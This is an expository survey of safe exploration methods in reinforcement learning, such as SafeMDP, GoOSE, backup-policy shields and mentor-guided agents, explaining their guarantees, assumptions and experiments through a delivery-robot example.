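Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state below the threshold during the whole run. (Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, so a small δ is cautious. Moldovan and Abbeel use the same letter for the chance of success.)

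The same theorem shows that, after a finite number of measurements, the agent's region contains every state it could certify by knowing the safety values inside the region to within ε, and only states it could certify with perfect measurements. Turchetta and colleagues call this complete exploration and believe it was the first such result for Markov decision processes with a safety constraint. In the row of cells, complete exploration with a small enough ε ends at cell 3.

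The theorem also gives an upper limit on the number of measurements. Halving ε at least quadruples this limit. The limit is also larger when safety values can change quickly from one state to the next, because each measurement then provides less information about nearby states.

### The rover and the crater

Turchetta and colleagues used a height map from the same coordinates on Mars, with squares of 1 metre instead of 20. The 120 by 70 metre area contained a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. The rover could handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 to be cautious. They ran SafeMDP and four simpler methods for 525 rounds each, or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move.

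| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| Without expanders | Made no unsafe move but explored only a small part of the area |
| Without the return test | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety threshold | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

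The comparison is useful because each simpler method lacks one part of SafeMDP and fails in the way one would expect. It is still a simulation on a single map, and the theorem doesn't cover it. To make the proof work, β has to follow the formula

β = 2B + 300 · I · ln³(t/δ)

where B is a limit on how irregular the safety function is, I measures how much t observations can reveal about it, and ln is the natural logarithm. With δ = 0.05 and I = 1, the bounds after the first measurement lie about 90 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A rover with margins that wide would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead, which aims at safety in each round separately and not over the whole run. They also tuned the model's other settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

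### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The row of cells shows why the estimate of L matters. If the designer had assumed that the safety value changes by at most 0.5 per cell, the first measurement's lower bound of 2.5 would have been enough to certify cells 1 to 5, and the robot could have driven into cell 4. An estimate that is too high is safe but can prevent exploration. With L = 3, for example, the robot would never leave cell 0.

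Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied SafeOpt, the method that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt is designed to find the best settings of a machine without trying unsafe ones. To their knowledge, every existing implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical safety margin with a rule of thumb. To test how often this leads to violations, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a margin of two standard deviations, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. No runs did when they used a margin from a newer, tighter formula and the correct value for the function's irregularity.

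The 29% figure applies to one function and would differ for others. In a related test with 100 functions, the share of data sets for which the margin was too narrow varied enormously between functions. But a designer with a new machine cannot know which kind of function the machine has.

The newer formula solves only part of the problem, because someone must still supply a limit on the function's irregularity. SafeOpt and SafeMDP measure irregularity by the function's *norm* in a particular mathematical space, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive a limit on this norm from what engineers usually know. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that a limit that is too low may lead to unsafe exploration, and one that is too high to excessive caution. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt has no formal guarantee if the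 designer simply picks a number.

PACSBO estimates the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for a method that does so. But no finite set of measurements can rule out a sudden drop between them, so such a guarantee still requires some assumption about the function.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to replace the norm with quantities an engineer can judge. Their method, LoSBO, needs only L and a limit on the measurement error. If the instrument in cell 0 reads 3.0 and is never wrong by more than 0.5, the true value is at least 2.5. LoSBO uses the statistical model only to choose where to measure next, so a mistake in the model wastes time but doesn't cause a violation. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations.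 This seems the most sensible approach where such knowledge exists, but it doesn't help with dangers that nearby measurements don't reveal, such as a mine under level ground.

### Exploring only what the task needs

SafeMDP tries to certify every state it can, including those of no use to the agent. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes GoOSE, an algorithm that directs exploration toward a goal. An ordinary planner, which needn't be safe, suggests a state to visit. If the state is already certified as safe, the agent goes there. If not, the agent takes measurements that could show whether the state is safe. If even the most favourable values consistent with the data would not certify it, GoOSE discards the suggestion and the planner makes another.

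GoOSE also certifies long stretches of states in one pass. In the row of cells, it adds cells 1 and 2 together, while SafeMDP adds cell 1 in one round and cell 2 in the next because each new state has to be one move from the known safe region.

In 64 simulated trips on maps of 16 places on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to the goal, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. On smaller artificial maps, it needed about 40% as many measurements. GoOSE keeps the same guarantees in theory, but these experiments also used a fixed margin instead of the one in the proof.

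### When the agent doesn't know where its moves lead

SafeMDP and GoOSE both assume the agent knows the result of every move, which is reasonable for a slow rover on firm ground but much less so on sand. Even Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which allows for moves with uncertain results, needs a known rule that gives the result of a move once the agent has seen the terrain.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption for deterministic moves and assume instead that the same action has similar results in similar states. Suppose a robot has driven forward from 2.0 metres and arrived at 3.0, and from 3.0 metres and arrived at 4.1. If results can differ by at most 1.2 times the difference between starting points, driving forward from 2.5 metres must end within 0.6 metres of both 3.0 and 4.1, and so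 between 3.5 and 3.6 metres. The robot may try the action if every point in that interval is safe, which here means that the robot has a known way back to its starting region. The guarantee holds with certainty, provided that observations are exact and the limit of 1.2 is correct.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to moves with random results whose probabilities the agent knows. A state joins the region only if the agent can get there and back without leaving the certified states, whatever the random results of its moves. If the robot in the row of cells sometimes slid one cell too far, it could no longer drive forward from cell 2, because it might end up in cell 4. Shinde and colleagues also apply the idea to a robot arm that has to push unknown objects without causing damage. Their assumptions still include smoothness and a safe start.

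*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) allows for actions with random results whose probabilities are unknown. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. The designer gives the agent a list of *analogies*, each with a limit on how much the probabilities of corresponding results can differ between two situations. The agent then applies what it learns in the harmless situation to the dangerous one. With high probability, it never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it comes close to the best safe policy after a limited number of poor steps.

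These analogies replace the assumption of smoothness. They can connect situations that are far apart, such as the two ropes, without having to connect neighbours that differ, such as the two sides of a kerb. But somebody has to supply them, and a wrong analogy is as dangerous as a wrong value of L. The agent also has to know beforehand which actions do immediate harm. It learns which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every available action is harmful.

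Other work relaxes further conditions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) lets the danger change over time, and *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the guarantee of complete exploration in finite time to continuous movement, such as a car's. In *ActSafe* (2024), the agent learns a model of its dynamics as it explores. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that, in this setting, learning the model and enlarging the safe region depend on each other.

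None of these methods does without a safe start.

### Safe regions that the agent can't reach

Under SafeMDP and GoOSE, cells 5 and 6 remain off-limits no matter how many measurements the robot takes. SafeOpt has the same limitation when an engineer uses it to tune a controller. Low and high settings can both be safe while those in between make the machine unstable. If SafeOpt starts on one side of the unstable range, it never reaches the other, even if the best setting is there.

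*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a controller, unlike a robot in a row of cells, can jump from one setting to another. The method first learns which physical states a trusted setting can still recover from. It then tries an unproven setting and switches back if the machine reaches the edge of those states. If that never happens, the new setting counts as safe, and exploration continues around it. Baumann and colleagues demonstrated this on a real pendulum balanced by a rotating arm. Under their assumptions, the method finds the best safe setting overall and avoids failures with high probability.

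*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses data from a related task instead. If a similar machine has already run safely at the high settings, its data can serve as direct evidence that those settings are safe. In the paper's tests, the method explored several separate safe regions, while the methods it was compared with stayed in the one where they started.

Neither method would get the delivery robot to cell 5, even with proof that the cell is safe, because the robot would have to drive through cell 4. It would need another road or somebody to carry it across.

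## Exploring with a learned model and a backup policy

SafeMDP's rover knows where each move will take it, but many agents don't. On its first rainy day, the delivery robot knows where the kerb is, but it can learn how far it will slide only by braking in the rain.

Most methods for this situation follow the same procedure:

1. The designer supplies a backup policy that is safe from the start, such as driving slowly and braking early.
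2. The agent fits a world model to its data. The model predicts the next state and gives a margin of error, which is wide where the agent has little data. Every model that stays within these margins is still *plausible*.
3. The agent plans something new. A program checks whether the backup policy could still take over in time under every plausible model.
4. The agent carries out the plan if it passes. If it doesn't, the backup policy acts instead.
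5. The agent adds what happened to its data and repeats the procedure from step 2.

Suppose the robot has 4 metres in which to stop, and its brakes slow it by between 1 and 3 metres per second squared on wet ground. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v, where b is the braking rate. Even with the weakest plausible brakes, it can stop from 2.8 metres per second, so it may drive that fast. After braking from that speed, it finds that b is between 1.8 and 2.2, so it may now drive at 3.8 metres per second. If the true rate is 2, further tests bring the limit closer to 4 metres per second, but never above it.

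The check only requires the agent to know that the backup policy could rescue it, not how its whole plan will turn out. The same is true in PS2-RL, which has an exact model.

### Pessimism about safety, optimism about reward

The program checks safety using the worst plausible model. If it had used the most optimistic one, the robot would have driven at 4.9 metres per second. With a true braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, it would then have needed 6 metres to stop and ended up 2 metres past the kerb.

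The agent assumes the best about reward, because a mistake there loses only a few points, whereas a mistake about safety may mean losing the robot. Suppose its usual route earns 80 points, and a new route is safe under every plausible model but could earn anything from 60 to 95. An agent that assumed the worst would value the new route at 60 and never try it. An agent that assumes the best values it at 95 and tries it. If the route turns out to earn 65, the robot loses 15 points on one trip and learns that its usual route is better.

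Optimism about reward isn't always enough, because the best policy may not pass the safety check at first. The robot may have to collect data where it expects little reward to enlarge the set of plans that pass. For example, it can learn how well its brakes hold on a slope by taking a slow detour down a gentle ramp, and that data may later allow the fastest route, down a steep ramp, to pass the check. Methods such as ActSafe collect this kind of data in a separate first phase that ignores reward. Wendl and colleagues point out that the agent may perform arbitrarily badly during that phase.

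### Two earlier versions

García and Fernández developed an early form of the fallback. Their agent treats a state as unknown if it is too far from every state in its memory, and in unknown states a teacher chooses the action instead. The teacher can be a person or a simple control program. The method requires no world model, but distance from familiar states is only a rough guide to danger, because a position just over the kerb is very close to positions the robot knows well.

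Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combined learning with a proof of safety based on a *Lyapunov function*. This function gives each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If a policy lowers the number at every step, the system moves towards a resting point and can't leave the region, just as the ball can't roll out of the bowl. A program can check that the number falls under every plausible model, let the agent collect data inside the region that passes, and then enlarge the region as the margins of error shrink. Wendl and colleagues note that the method relies on somebody resetting the system at every time step, and that it divides the state space into a grid, which is feasible only with few state variables.

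### Handing over during a run

Before every action, the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* checks whether the backup policy could still return the agent, within N steps, to a region that the policy never leaves. Because the model is a Gaussian process, the shield can use a formula to compute an ellipsoid for each step that should contain the true state with high probability. The agent may take the action if every ellipsoid avoids the undesired states and the last one lies inside the region.

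The designer chooses how much risk to allow at each step, and the risks add up. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%, so the agent has at least a 90% chance of avoiding undesired states throughout the run. Checking an action with random simulations instead of a formula would take about 46,000 simulations to establish a risk that small.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the model's margins of error are correct, and that the predictions follow a bell curve closely enough. The last assumption is doubtful for predictions many steps ahead. In the tasks with obstacles, the predicted states failed a statistical test for a bell curve at every step from the 12th to the 20th. With 5,000 samples, the test would detect even small deviations, so the actual deviations may be minor. But the shield allows a risk of only 1 in 100,000 per step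 in most tasks, and the probability of such rare events is sensitive to the exact shape of the curve.

The designer also has to supply the backup policy and the region that policy never leaves. In one test, where a simulated one-legged robot had to learn to hop, the researchers derived the backup policy from the simulator's dynamics. So the designer evidently needs a world model to build the backup policy, even though the agent starts without one.

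After training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. CPO had none in two tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian had none in one. The shield sometimes greatly reduced the reward. When a cart had to move at a given speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent scored 31 points on average, while CPO scored 152 and stayed safe 98% of the time.

Violations also occurred early in training, before the model's margins were correct. This is a serious weakness, because an agent most needs protection when it knows little. On the hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot never fell and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, so this result shows only that the backup policy can keep the robot standing still.

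SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, works with a limit on expected cost instead of a list of undesired states. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · (predicted cost of the action and of the backup policy afterwards) < d

where t is the number of steps so far and d is the limit. If not, the backup policy acts. Finding the worst plausible model would take too much computation, so the program uses the most likely model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the result is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model.

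Suppose the limit is 1, the robot has used up 0.3, and discounting is negligible. Its next proposed action has a predicted cost of 0.4 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.5. The total is 1.2, so the backup policy takes over. Once the robot has more data, the penalty may fall to 0.1, which would bring the total down to 0.8 and allow the action.

The agent practises inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the backup policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would have collected from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers if it can safely collect more reward by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to seek better rewards and to enlarge the set of plans that pass, so SOOPER needs no separate phase for either.

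Besides safety during training, Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on total regret, measured against the best safe policy. After N episodes it is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ hardly grows, an agent that trains for 100 times as many episodes has about 10 times the total regret, so its average regret per episode falls to a tenth. Earlier guarantees of this type covered only the policy at the end of training. The proof requires Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply and irregularly the dynamics can vary, and a backup policy that meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start.

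In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies with slightly wrong dynamics and then let the agent continue learning with the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks and did at least as well as every other method that also stayed within it. It also worked on a task where the agent saw only small greyscale images.

They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and it started with a backup policy from a simulator. In five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy.

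### Checking a policy before it runs

A program can also test a whole policy in advance, so that nothing has to take over during the run. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called SBSRL. It draws M complete world models at random and accepts a policy only if

expected cost in model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M

With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the real world. Nobody knows which one, so the policy has to pass the test in all of them. The margin Δ covers the difference between the closest model and the real world. As data come in, the program corrects any model that falls outside the margins of error, so the test becomes less strict.

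To encourage exploration, SBSRL requires each run to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than giving a bonus for it. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the agent follows it. If no safe policy does, there is little left to learn, and training ends.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. Training also ends after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy, where "optimal" means the best policy the agent can reach from its initial safe policies through gradual changes that are all safe. The agent cannot reach a better policy if doing so requires passing through unsafe ones, just as the delivery robot could not reach the safe cells beyond cell 4 in the row it explored.

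The assumptions are similar to SOOPER's. In particular, the designer needs at least one policy that stays below the cost limit by some margin under every model that is plausible at the start.

In simulation, SBSRL used 30 sampled models to learn to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five training runs per task. It stayed within the limit throughout. A version that tested policies only in the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks, which is good evidence that checking many models helps the agent stay within it.

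Vignola and colleagues also trained a race car, starting from a policy based on recordings of real drives. Over three training runs, the car improved on this policy and stayed within the limit on energy lost in collisions. Any limit above zero would still permit a light bump.

All these methods assume something about the dynamics. ReCORS, the method in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by using *conformal prediction* to measure how wrong the learned model is. In the simplest version of conformal prediction, the designer records 99 runs of the policy, notes the model's largest error in each, and takes the 90th smallest of these errors as the margin. In a new run under the same conditions, there is then at least a 90% chance that the model's errors all stay within this margin, whatever the dynamics are.

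The program next picks N new starting states, predicts K steps from each, and widens the predictions by the margin. A starting state passes if the widened predictions avoid all undesired states. The guarantee is

probability of a safe run ≥ (share that passes − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

where α is the chance that an error exceeds the margin and δ is the chance that the sample of starting states is misleading. Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the guarantee is only (1 − 0.03) · 0.9 · 0.95, or about 83%. A smaller α would raise this ceiling but would widen the margin, so fewer starting states might pass.

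The proof has a gap because it assumes that the margin is reliable for each starting state, while ordinary conformal prediction ensures this only on average over them. The error is small if nearly all starting states pass, because one can then subtract α from the share that passes instead of multiplying it by 1 − α and get almost the same result.

ReCORS has no backup policy, and nothing protects the agent while it learns. The agent starts by taking random actions to collect data for its model. During training, ReCORS rewards the policy for passing the safety check and gradually extends the check to cover more steps.

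On a task with a pole on a cart, it certified the policy for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds at 20 steps per second), while none of the five methods it was compared with had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second). Two of the other methods also had long guarantees for simulated drones, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place.

### The four methods compared

| | SOOPER | Recovery-based shielding | SBSRL | ReCORS |
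|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the designer supplies** | Backup policy within the cost limit; limits on how the dynamics vary | Backup policy and a region it never leaves | A policy safely below the cost limit; limits on how the dynamics vary | Recorded runs of the policy |
| **When the check happens** | Before each action | Before each action | Before each episode | After training, for K steps |
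| **What the proof limits** | Expected cost of each episode | Chance of entering an undesired state in a run | Expected cost of each episode | Chance of entering an undesired state within K steps |
| **Does it cover training?** | Yes | Only once the model's margins are correct | Yes | No |
| **Tests on a physical robot** | Race car, five training runs | None | Race car, three training runs | None |

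SOOPER and SBSRL protect the agent starting with the first episode, but only on average. They also assume that somebody returns the agent to a starting state after each episode, which is easy with a model car in a laboratory but much harder with a delivery robot that has crashed outdoors. Recovery-based shielding limits the chance of any violation in a run, which is usually what a designer wants. But it needs the most knowledge in advance, and its protection failed early in training.

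### Proofs and experiments with different models

The proofs for SOOPER and SBSRL apply to Gaussian processes, but both race cars used *ensembles* of neural networks. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task, and the program uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Ensembles replaced Gaussian processes because the computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long.

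Nobody has proved that the truth lies within the range of an ensemble's predictions. Where the networks have no data, they may all be wrong in the same way, just as simulators that leave out the same effect are. Wendl and colleagues found the uncertainty estimates reliable in their experiments. The race car experiments are therefore good evidence that the methods can work, but they don't show that the theorems hold for neural networks.

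Even the experiments with Gaussian processes fall far short of what the proofs require. For SBSRL, the number of sampled models must be at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n · (B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how irregular the dynamics are, and φ grows with how close to the truth one of the models has to be. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, this comes to about 66,000 models for two state variables and 1.5 billion for four. The experiments used 30. Vignola and colleagues explain that the formula covers the worst case for a very general class of problems and that far fewer models are enough in practice.

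SOOPER's proof is similarly demanding. It multiplies the model's uncertainty by

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ

where C is at least the highest possible cost of a step, β is the width of the margins of error and σ is the size of the random noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the factor is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the predicted cost, and the backup policy would almost never hand over control.

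*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that approximate Gaussian processes are faster than exact ones but tend to underestimate uncertainty. Conformal prediction could correct this, but it requires new data to resemble the data used to set the margin. A learning agent keeps changing its policy and model, so this condition easily fails.

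Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the margin while the agent learns. After each step, the program updates the share of errors that may exceed the margin:

new share = old share + step size · (target share − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the share, which widens the margin, and each step without a miss narrows the margin slightly. The program adds the margin to a control barrier function, so the agent stays farther from the boundary when its model has recently been wrong.

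They tested this on a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated quadrotor, running each experiment 100 times. The agents started with incorrect models. The quadrotor's model, for example, had a mass of 0.8 kilograms instead of 1 and left out the wind. With the barrier function alone, 19% of the cart experiments and none of the quadrotor experiments were free of violations, though most violations were small. Adding the margin raised these figures to 100% and 98%.

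This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a method's safety can depend on its uncertainty estimates. The theorem guarantees less than the results show, because its 2% chance of failure applies to each step, not to a whole run. The adjustment also widens the margin only after the model has been wrong, for example when the robot drives from dry ground onto ice.

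## Exploring when the world may contain unknown traps

The agents in the last section could reject an action before trying it because the designer had assumed something about the world, such as smooth dynamics. Cohen and colleagues assume almost nothing, and study an agent whose world could be anything a computer program can simulate. The same state may never occur twice, the rules may change over time, any action may lead into a trap, and nobody resets the agent.

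Cohen and colleagues consider such an agent that is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable world, its expected future reward gets ever closer to the best it could achieve from its current position. This requirement is weak in one way, because the agent may make any number of mistakes first and isn't penalised for being in a trap. They prove that it is still enough to doom the agent.

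### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem applies to any event E that could happen to the agent. If the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable world, and the true world meets one condition, then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible to the agent.

An event is *accessible* if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least a minimum probability ε. A delivery robot's own destruction is accessible if the robot drives past a canal every day. According to the theorem, the robot will eventually be destroyed or permanently lose the ability to destroy itself, for example by locking itself in a shed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a capable agent in the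 physical world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The condition, called "No Heaven", rules out worlds in which the agent's expected future reward approaches 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards from then on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it also keeps receiving lower ones.

The theorem holds for every event, so it doesn't depend on any particular definition of destruction. If E is "the robot knocks down a pedestrian", the robot eventually either knocks one down or becomes unable to.

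### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the "try everything" lemma. In any situation that keeps recurring, an asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often.

Suppose the robot often passes a ramp beside the canal, has driven down it twice, and never does so again. The lemma shows that this is impossible:

1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the robot drives down the ramp a third time. From then on, every reward is 1.
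2. Since the robot never makes the third trip, its experience is the same in both worlds, and so is its behaviour.
3. In the second world, the robot could get a reward of 1 forever by driving down the ramp once more. Because of the No Heaven condition, its expected reward stays below that by some margin.
4. The second world is computable, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in every computable world, which contradicts the assumption.

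The same argument works for the fourth trip and every later one. The proof extends it one step at a time to courses of action that take several steps.

The theorem has a short proof. If each trip down the ramp has a probability of at least ε of ending in the canal, the chance of surviving n trips is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 trips and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as n grows.

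Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of this result for agents that approach the best possible reward only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being accessible at a steady long-run frequency.

### Agents that the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem places no limit on how long an agent can go before it makes the fatal attempt. The known agents of this type explore less and less often, so a robot could reach the end of its working life first.

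The result also doesn't cover agents that assume more about the world. The proof depends on the second world being possible, and an agent that can rule that world out doesn't have to keep testing for it. The result doesn't cover agents that settle for less than asymptotic optimality either. For example, SafeMDP never enters places it can't certify as safe, however much reward they might offer.

Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that can't exclude a computable world in advance. One of their own examples, AIXI, shows that this is too broad. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gives every computable world some probability and maximises its expected reward, but it is not asymptotically optimal because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

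A simplified version of the example has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward of 1, and probability 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each possible *i*, so the probability that action 1 gives 1 from the start (*i* = 0) is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that receiving 1 forever has value 1.

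If the agent always takes action 0, its expected value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at the start, and continues with it only if it pays, the value is

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

so exploring is worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and earns nothing. This rules out every *i* up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Trying it again at any later step is worth at most

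(102/103) · 0.9 · 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries action 1 again, even though it might start to pay at step 101.

This behaviour is reasonable, and people do the same. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. But an agent that stops exploring for this reason is only as safe as its initial beliefs. If it starts out nearly certain that the ramp leads to a short cut, it will drive down the ramp.

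### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it decides to explore, it lets a mentor choose the action.

Mentee starts with a probability for every computable world and for each of a list of policies the mentor might follow. It asks more often when it expects to learn more, either about the world or about the mentor:

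probability of asking = sum over m ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ k < m of min(1, η · G(m, k)/m) / (m²(m + 1))

G(m, k) is how much information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps, and η sets how readily it asks. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 5 bits from a single step adds 25 percentage points to the probability of asking. The formula includes earlier expectations so that the mentor is likely to stay in control long enough to finish a multi-step demonstration.

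Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, provided that the true world and the mentor's policy are among Mentee's hypotheses and that discounting makes the distant future negligible:

- The probability of asking approaches zero.
- Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position.

The first holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep gaining information forever. Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn. If its own policy earned less, it would switch to the mentor's.

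The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave 1 point with probability 0.75, and others held traps that made an agent lose 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked its mentor for help on about 6.7% of steps.

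Mentee started with the information that each cell was empty or contained a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The test therefore shows that a mentor can keep an exploring agent out of traps of a known kind, but it is weak evidence about dangers that the agent's starting information doesn't cover.

When Mentee doesn't ask the mentor, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, which isn't guaranteed to be safe. If Mentee wrongly concludes from other ramps that this one leads to a short cut, it may drive into the canal without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could destroy the agent in this way. The reward guarantee wouldn't prevent it, because a mentor who took over at the bottom of the canal would earn no more than Mentee.

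### Assuming that anything new could be fatal

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter address this weakness by making the agent pessimistic when it acts by itself. The agent considers its most probable world models, including just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, such as 95%. A policy's worst-case value is its expected reward under the least favourable of these models, and the agent uses robust optimisation to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value.

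To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws a world model and a mentor model from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case value is zero, which means that it can't find any policy it trusts.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually asks with a probability close to zero and does at least as well as its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety guarantee for its own actions. For any event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time without the mentor is at least

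1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world model. The number c compares this with the probability of a second model, which is identical except that all rewards are zero after E happens.

The proof works because the agent has no evidence against the second model until E happens. Suppose E is "the robot drives down the ramp". Before the first trip, both models predict the same observations, so the second remains c times as probable as the first. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the second model. Driving down the ramp then has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot does something else or asks the mentor.

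This guarantee is unusual in this field because the designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. It is also demanding, since a 99% guarantee with w = 0.01 and c = 0.001 requires the agent to consider models that cover 99.99999% of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a while first would raise w and make this easier, but Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is computationally tractable only with very simple classes of models.

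The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the ramp leads to a shortcut, the pessimistic robot will probably never find it unless the mentor drives down the ramp first. The robot can still improve on the mentor by choosing more carefully among familiar actions. In one example from the paper, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

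### Taking only actions the mentor might take

Kosoy makes stronger assumptions and obtains a stronger guarantee about reward. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is correct. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the mentor's policy. The mentor can otherwise be mediocre, but it must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least a small probability in every state.

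The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action in this state under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates the choice to the mentor and learns from the result. For example, if one remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor never turns left at a corner, the agent won't turn left there on its own. If the mentor then turns left, the agent can discard that hypothesis.

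Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the beginning, so regret includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. For an agent with a planning horizon of about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore reduces the bound on average regret per step to a tenth and raises the bound on delegations tenfold.

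Those are few questions for such a long horizon, but both bounds also grow roughly with N^1.5, so a million hypotheses would multiply them by about a billion. Even a million is a small number of hypotheses about how a city works. The designer also has to choose the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

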